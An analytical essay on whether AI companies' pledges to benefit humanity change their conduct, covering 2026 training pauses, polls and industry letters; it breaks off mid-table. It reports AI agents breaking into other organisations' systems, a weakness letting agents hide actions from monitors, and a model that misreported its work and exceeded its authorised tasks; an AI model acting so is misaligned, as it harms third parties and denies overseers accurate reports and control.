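The appeals court's decision could make other companies less willing to set limits, because a supplier without them would have given the government much less to complain about. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe, the judges thought this concern was reasonable partly because Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and because Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would break its terms of use.

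### The training pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, after AI agents at each company got around restrictions and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported the first of OpenAI's pauses, and OpenAI described the timing of that pause in *Path to Astra* in September. Anthropic announced its measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

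| Company and month | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training that prepares models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; the largest run started again on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
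| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October | Release cancelled |

OpenAI's pauses in training have ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same date for the restart, which OpenAI disclosed on 23 October.

A company with no mission would probably have paused too. If its software breaks into other people's computers, it faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it has selfish reasons to repair its test environments before continuing.

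OpenAI's own explanation supports this. Its statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, covers software patches, tighter network restrictions and better monitoring, but doesn't mention OpenAI's duty to humanity. The company resumed training once it was satisfied with the repairs. If it had paused because it doubted whether anyone should build such systems, software patches would not have resolved that doubt.

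OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

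The laboratories also had reason to be careful because looking careless could bring more government restrictions. In June the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Anthropic's training pause is weak evidence of the mission's influence for the same reasons. It also doesn't seem to have delayed the company's products for long, since Anthropic launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, four weeks after announcing the pause.

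### The model OpenAI didn't release

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test case because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

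OpenAI gave up a release it had planned for ChatGPT and for Codex, its coding tool, cancelling it the day before its annual developer conference. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, so the company doesn't lose everything it spent.

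Jain spoke of safety, so the mission may well have influenced the decision to cancel the release. But these faults would also have made GPT-6.1 Astra a poor product. Jain described a trade-off in which OpenAI had made the model more persistent with difficult tasks, and it then did more than it had permission to do. A customer who asks an AI to change one file, then finds that it changed ten and reported only one, will look for another supplier, so an ordinary software company might also have cancelled the release.

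Legal pressure is another possible cause. Asianet Newsable also reports that Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that same week. But the lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite it.

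That earlier release also makes OpenAI's standard hard to understand from outside, because OpenAI released a model that it considered dangerous in some respects. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit new weaknesses in secure systems without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute found the model more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The foundation's safety committee could have stopped either release, but neither Rai nor Mint mentions the committee.

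Separating the mission's influence from commercial caution would require a model that customers wanted and that mainly endangered other people. Anthropic's Mythos comes close. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of unknown weaknesses in nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic held it back from general release and in June released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Some customers, including honest security researchers, would have paid well for the original. Fear of lawsuits could have led to the same decision, but the mission is at least a plausible part of the reason here.

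### Scores for keeping commitments

These cases all involve well-known companies in a few dramatic months. Two studies instead apply the same questions to many companies.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration announced in 2023, such as testing models for dangers and protecting them from theft. The scores are based on what the companies had disclosed publicly, judged against specific criteria for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was just over 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places with at least 60% each.

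The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. A company may have good security and say little about it, so a zero doesn't show that it left the files unprotected. Apple had less time to act on the commitments because it joined a year after the first signatories.

High scores don't show that the commitments changed anything either. A laboratory that already tested its models before signing could score well without giving up any product. The commitments were often vague, and nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept them. The study is therefore good evidence of how much companies disclose, but it can't separate the effect of a promise from what companies would have done anyway.

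The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. Its July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents up to 3 June and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. Seven experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
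|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

In one passage the report gives OpenAI an overall C+, but its score falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires.

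The three companies at the top all say they want AI to benefit humanity, and xAI, which gave up its status as a benefit corporation, received an F. These grades may not show that the promise makes a company more careful, because the top three are also rich and publish a lot, and one of the six areas graded is how much information a company shares. Leaving that area out of the published grades keeps the top four companies in the same order, though Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai. The other areas still depend heavily on public documents, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly in them too.

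The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral judge. One of its indicators is whether a company's leaders endorsed its own 2025 statement demanding that prohibition. Two of the reviewers, Russell and David Krueger, have long warned about the dangers of AI. Readers who doubt the grades can still check the finding about pause pledges, because the companies published both the old and new versions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took that finding as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were weakening before governments had anything durable to replace them.

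### Whether a code of ethics changes engineers' decisions

A promise could also work by influencing the engineers who build the systems. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested a version of this idea with the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, which is written for computing professionals. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. Participants who were told to consider the code while deciding didn't give detectably different answers from the control group.

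This experiment gives much better evidence about cause than the case studies do, because the two groups differed only in whether they had the code in front of them. But the participants answered hypothetical questions alone, with no manager to overrule them and nothing at stake. Many may already have known what a professional code would recommend. The experiment also predates the policies of today's AI laboratories, so it did not test them.

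Google employees who already opposed Project Maven in 2018 wanted the company to commit itself in writing. Employees can cite a written commitment when they object to a contract, as long as the company hasn't removed it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord begins with another appeal to benefit, in this case "a positive future for the American people and the world", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Nadella, who had written that AI isn't worth pursuing unless it helps humanity, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

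The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The audit and the board committee are the most useful parts because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor and appointed a committee.

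However, the accord repeats the main weakness of the 2023 commitments. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common auditor or testing method. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and the quoted text doesn't require anyone to publish the results. It also doesn't require a company to stop training or withhold a model while it fixes a problem. A company could choose a lenient auditor, keep the report private and release the model on schedule without breaking its word.

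The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. For now the administration prefers what Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about 1 February 2027.

Signing requires little change from companies that already have most of these controls. xAI has more to change, because it wasn't among the 2023 signatories and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. If xAI sets one up, and that team or the board committee delays a model that Musk wants to release, the accord will have held back a product that the company would otherwise have sold.

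## Effects on public opinion and news coverage of AI risk

Companies and campaigners try to win public support by saying that AI should benefit humanity. How well this works depends on what people already believe, whether the message changes their minds, and what newspapers report to people who never see the original. Pollsters have studied beliefs about AI thoroughly, but researchers know much less about the effects of messages and news coverage.

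### Hopes and fears about AI

More Americans use AI than in 2024, but they haven't become more hopeful about it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. Most of the rest expected good and bad effects equally.

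People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, which 23% expected to be positive and 31% negative. Three in ten adults thought chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% thought they hurt it. Someone whose chatbot saves her an hour a day may still think AI will leave her town with fewer jobs. Appeals to AI that benefits humanity are about society as a whole, and people are more pessimistic about society than about themselves.

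AI experts are much more optimistic than the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the two groups using Pew's 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom Pew found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. In medical care, 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect. For the way people do their jobs, 73% of experts and 23% of the public did. The groups nearly agreed only on elections, at 11% and 9%. The Next Web (2026) reports that 56% of experts and 17% of the public were positive about AI's effect on the United States as a whole.

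The experts may be more hopeful because they know more about what AI can do, although someone who understands language models may know little about hospitals or labour markets. They may also be more hopeful because people who expected AI to do harm were less likely to make a career in the field. The surveys can't separate these explanations.

Many other countries are more positive than the United States. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, and Stanford HAI reports that 59% thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, though 52% found them unnerving. That question was about products, which people can often choose not to use. The Seismic Foundation, a campaign group concerned about AI risk, used wording closer to the appeal when it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach,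 Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 31% were confident that AI will benefit humanity.

Much of the American public agrees with accelerationists that AI could advance medicine, but not that it should be developed faster. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults. Respondents thought AI could lead to medical breakthroughs, but most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down. In the Pew survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But most people in the CBS survey also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which would be difficult if only the United States slowed down.

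### How the question changes the answer

Percentages like these depend heavily on the answers a pollster offers. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good and 9% think it does more good than harm. The other 52% chose the middle answer, that it does equal amounts of both.

In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people about AI in their day-to-day lives without offering a middle answer. ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked in October whether AI was good or bad for society, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results. According to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), Gallup asked people in 2025 to choose between two descriptions of AI: the latest in a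 long line of technologies that people learn to use to improve their lives, or a technology very different from earlier ones that threatened to harm people and society.

| Survey | What people judged | Middle answer | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Bentley, 2026 | AI's overall effect | Yes | 9% | 39% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Effect on society over 20 years | Yes | 16% | 40% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Effect on their daily lives | No | 34% | 55% |
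| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | Effect on society | No | 42% | 57% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Which of two descriptions fits AI | No | 49% | 49% |

When a question offers no middle answer, roughly four to five times as many people call AI good as in Gallup's 2026 survey. Some of the difference may come from the subject or the date, but two Gallup questions from 2025 show a similar gap. When people could choose a middle answer, 31% said AI did more harm than good. When they couldn't, 49% picked the description of AI as a threat.

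Using Gallup polls taken a year apart, an executive could accurately cite half of Americans as expecting AI to improve lives, and a campaigner could cite fewer than one in ten as thinking it does more good than harm.

People may also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, found that the public poorly understood what AI is and how it works. Its researchers ran a pilot survey to learn how people define AI before they tested any messages, according to *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Two respondents with the same views can give opposite answers if one is thinking of a chatbot and the other of a superintelligence.

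### The polls on human control

The Future of Life Institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* along with the results of an online poll of 1,004 likely American voters, conducted on 19–20 February 2026. Accounts of the poll give support for human control as 80%, 83% or 8 to 1 because they cite different questions.

| Result | What respondents were answering |
|---|---|
| 80% to 10%, or 8 to 1 | Which of two visions of AI's future they preferred |
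| 77% to 11% | Whether AI must stay under human control, or should have more independence for the sake of speed and scale |
| 83% | Whether they agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly |
| 85% | Whether they agreed that people should have the authority and capacity to understand, guide, limit and override AI |

The institute called the two visions Statement A and Statement B. In Statement A, AI serves people rather than replacing them. People stay in charge, society prevents the concentration of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies are accountable for harm. In Statement B, AI progresses fast without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

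The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reported the result as an 8-to-1 preference for human control over development speed. But respondents couldn't answer on that point alone. A mother who worried only about chatbots and children had good reason to choose Statement A, even if she wanted AI to develop quickly. Someone who wanted both fast development and strict liability for companies could not choose a statement that matched both views.

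Statement A also includes the appeal to benefit, because it describes AI that serves people. Statement B includes no comparable benefit, such as earlier cures or staying ahead of China. Accelerationists would be unlikely to accept it as a summary of their position, because such benefits are why they want speed. A fairer pair of statements would have given each side's best reasons.

Hardin attaches the 83% figure to the principle "Humanity must remain in control of AI" and calls that the most popular principle in the poll. But the institute's report gives 83% for both the off-switch and honest claims about what AI systems can do, and 85% for the authority to override AI. Such principles are also easy to agree with, and few people would object to an off-switch unless the pollster mentioned something they would have to give up for it.

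Pollsters can avoid bundling several issues by varying each feature separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this method, called a conjoint experiment, to study regulation. Respondents compare two proposed rules, which can differ in whether they are meant to protect people or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms write them, and whether they are national or international. With enough comparisons, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to respondents.

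Most people would probably still favor human control if the question were worded more fairly. In the institute's poll, 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters chose Statement A. King and Gavazzi (2026) of Ohio State University surveyed 501 Ohio adults for *Ohioans don't want AI to control us* and found that people across the political spectrum wanted to use AI productively, regulate it and keep humans in control. The size of the majority is much less certain, and 8 to 1 is a poor estimate of it.

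The wording of poll questions matters for more than publicity, because the declaration would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it, and someone would have to measure that support. In the institute's poll, 69% agreed with the prohibition, 9% disagreed, and 22% did neither. The result might have been different if the question had mentioned possible cures or a Chinese superintelligence.

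### Messages about benefits

Polls record opinions but can't show what caused them. In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different wordings of a message and compare the groups' answers, so they can attribute any difference to the wording.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that shows people the sentence that AI should benefit humanity and measures the effect. The closest study is *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), which added a single sentence to a national survey. Some participants read that, in some people's view, AI can improve lives, keep people safe and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it might disrupt lives and even end humanity.

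Among those who read the hopeful sentence, 59% supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read the frightening one and 58% of those who read neither. The one-point difference between the hopeful sentence and no message could easily be chance. Most participants had little experience of AI at the time, so the same sentence might have a different effect now.

Promises of specific benefits may affect public opinion more than general ones. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment that described AI's effect on the environment as either good or bad to a representative sample of 2,142 people in the United States. The positive message made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation, and more supportive of government subsidies to help people adopt AI.

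Critics who talk about ethics washing fear this effect, in which promises of benefit weaken the demand for rules. But Brodeur and colleagues tested claims about one subject, and readers can reasonably want fewer rules after learning that a technology does less damage than they thought. The slogan "AI that benefits humanity" contains no such information, so if it lowered support for regulation, that would be much better evidence for the critics.

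A direct test would compare responses to two versions of a company announcement that differ only in whether they include the promise to benefit humanity. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a similar design to study humanlike wording. Participants give their views, read about an AI system in either humanlike or plain language, and give their views again.

The researchers would also need to vary the speaker, because the same sentence might reassure people if it came from a doctor but make them suspicious if it came from a chief executive. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

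### Messages about catastrophe

Researchers have tested warnings more thoroughly, partly because some people argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI causes today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The researchers recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

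Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how large their impact would be.

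The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they ran many tests.

| What people rated | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
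| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines increased people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most ratings of immediate harm also rose slightly, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger Study 3.

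The article's title is a little stronger than these results support. The unadjusted p-value in Study 3 was 0.45, which implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true change could have been anything from a drop of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. The simple average of the changes in Studies 2 and 3 is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. A large distraction effect looks unlikely, but a small one on this measure remains possible.

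Another result suggests that some participants found the questions difficult. Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as that of immediate risks. Human extinction would be worse than biased software by any ordinary standard, so participants may have been considering how likely each outcome was.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers but do not show what happens to institutional agendas, research funding or regulators' attention. One group read about AI's benefits, but the article gives effect sizes only for the headlines about existential risk.

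Attending an evening discussion may change people's views on AI risk more than reading five headlines. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

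Before the event, these attendees were already far more worried than the general public, and 93% of them thought reducing the risk should be a global priority. Some may also have given higher numbers because they had just spent an evening with the author. Still, the survey shows that people who came to listen could change their views a lot, at least for that evening.

Hoes and Gilardi also do not report a follow-up survey of their participants, so neither study shows whether the change lasted a week. A warning that people forget within a day is unlikely to affect how they vote.

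### Messages that campaigners test

Campaigners have run their own tests of which messages make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, showed messages to 1,063 people. They found that messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

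Their three explanations are that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own experience. Consistent with the last explanation, internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

The campaign against nuclear weapons looks like a counterexample, since it mobilised millions of people against a threat to humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, AI risk should become easier to campaign on as people see examples of it.

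In the October 2026 poll by ABC, the *Post* and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger in the poll, including job losses at 65%. Earlier that year, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, the lowest figure among the dangers that The Pulse of NH lists, though about as many (34%) saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier.

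The Seismic Foundation has a stake in the answer, because it wants rules for AI and has signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. That is no reason to doubt the ranking, since a campaign that misjudged its own messages would waste its money. Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond the ranking, however, when they expect concern about everyday harms to create demand for structural measures against AI risk in general. A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots might be satisfied with age checks and take no interest in superintelligence.

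### What newspapers repeat

The available counts suggest that newspapers have covered AI's benefits at least as much as its risks, despite common complaints about alarmist coverage. Chuan and colleagues studied five American newspapers over roughly a decade and reported in 2019 that articles discussed benefits more often than risks. Nguyen and Hekman analysed thousands of stories from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between 2010 and 2021, and found that themes such as disinformation, cybercrime, surveillance and bias became more common.

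Studies of news coverage after ChatGPT's release have had mixed findings. Roe and Perkins read 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found that the headlines often alternated between AI's great promise and its serious danger. Xian and colleagues looked at American and international coverage of generative AI and found most of it neutral or positive, especially in business articles.

Journalists' choice of sources affects which benefits readers hear about. In 2018 Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute at Oxford studied eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Companies often promise benefits when they launch products, so coverage like this will repeat many of those promises.

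None of these studies measured how often the slogan appears, and all of them predate the hacking incidents and training pauses of 2026. They also can't show what readers thought of the articles. Hoes and Gilardi's participants remained more worried about immediate harms than about extinction even after reading five alarming headlines.

News articles can repeat a message almost unchanged. The News International presented the sentence about AI serving humanity as the declaration's central premise, repeated figures from the institute's poll, and quoted nobody who disagreed. In *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, Birnbaum (2026) reported on the Quinnipiac poll, a phone survey of 1,397 adults. The pollsters asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's lives. The 55% who expected more harm would include anyone who expected a great deal of good and slightly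 more harm, but the headline mentions only the harm.

### Advertising in the 2026 midterm campaign

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules both spent heavily. Birnbaum reports that AI billionaires such as Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. In February, the Future of Life Institute launched "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million. According to Hardin, it was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina by early March.

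These sums show how much the sponsors valued influencing public opinion, but not whether they succeeded. In the Quinnipiac poll, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. The institute's advertisements can explain little of that rise, because they had been running for only a few weeks and in a few states. People had other reasons to change their minds, including fears about jobs.

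Birnbaum describes data centres as one of the most potent AI issues in the campaign, and 65% of Americans opposed having one built in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. A candidate can oppose a data centre without taking any position on whether AI benefits humanity, so votes on such issues would be poor evidence about the slogan.

Researchers could measure the effect of the institute's campaign by comparing opinion in the five states where it ran with opinion in similar states, before and after the advertisements. They would have to allow for other political advertising in those states. They would get clearer evidence by showing randomly chosen voters the institute's advertisement, one from its opponents or neither, especially if they questioned the same voters again a month later.

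## Effects on discussion of risk inside the industry

AI developers hear the promise to benefit humanity from their own employers. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to slow AI down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two of his Anthropic co-founders among the signatories. By mid-September, the leaders of most large AI companies had taken a position on pacing, several of them in the name of humanity.

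### The employees' letter

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprints the whole text. Its first sentence is "AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that outcome is not guaranteed." The signatories then warn that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI might improve faster than people can understand or control it. "To realize AI's potential", they write, society may need the option to buy time. Accelerationists treat the benefits of AI as a reason for speed, but the signatories treat them as a reason to be able to slow down.

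The letter's signatories want technical and political tools that would let companies and countries slow down together, because competition discourages each from slowing alone. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi thinks this restraint helped to attract signatures, as did the word "pacing", which sounds milder than "pause" or "shutdown". He thinks the letter is deliberately ambiguous and expects that "stop" would have put off many signatories.

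Soares objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because AI also has the potential to kill everyone. He thinks the phrase makes AI sound like a good thing that needs a little care. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he argues, they would close it at once and wouldn't begin a joint statement with its benefits for commuters. The comparison is fair as a complaint about tone. But nobody can close every AI company in the world the way one authority can close a bridge, and the signatories wanted governments to work on that problem.

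Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI described its mission as working out how to ensure that AI "benefits everyone". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

### Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who trained new models at Anthropic, publicly resigned. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes his posts accusing Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private.

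Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that he found the company's efforts sincere. He left because he no longer believed any company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

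He rejected the argument from indispensability. In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, he explains that people at Anthropic understand the risks but think they have to get there first because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. He thought a private company should not take that gamble on everyone's behalf. He also urged researchers at the laboratories to use the moment to demand different conditions.

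Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Few managers would publicly agree with an accusation like Coxon's against their own company. According to Insider.gr, the missing plan was for aligning a superintelligence, and Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

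### Amodei's essay

Amodei published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. He begins with the medical progress he had already forecast in 2024, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He then turns to the risks and his main demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

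He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

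His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which it could carry out alone.

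Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by his own forecast the delay would also postpone cures. In the worked example on delay, which assumes AI would prevent every death, a two-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to make up for the lives lost. He could easily believe it would lower the risk that much. He also argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from models that weak.

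His appeal to AI's benefits justifies slowing development but also limits how much he would slow it. He writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, and that pacing development doesn't mean halting training. A reader who accepts both points will consider how fast to build the systems and spend little time on whether to build them at all. Soares made much the same complaint about the July letter.

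### One principle, six requests

Raj reports that Altman agreed with Amodei the same weekend and promised to admit evaluators too. Altman had also postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing until 2027, saying the company was focusing on safety. Musk posted "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, and mentioned his company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

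The table includes two more requests by Amodei, from The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The last column is a judgement about each company's interests, not anyone's motives.

| Executive | What he asked for or offered | How it fits his company's position |
|---|---|---|
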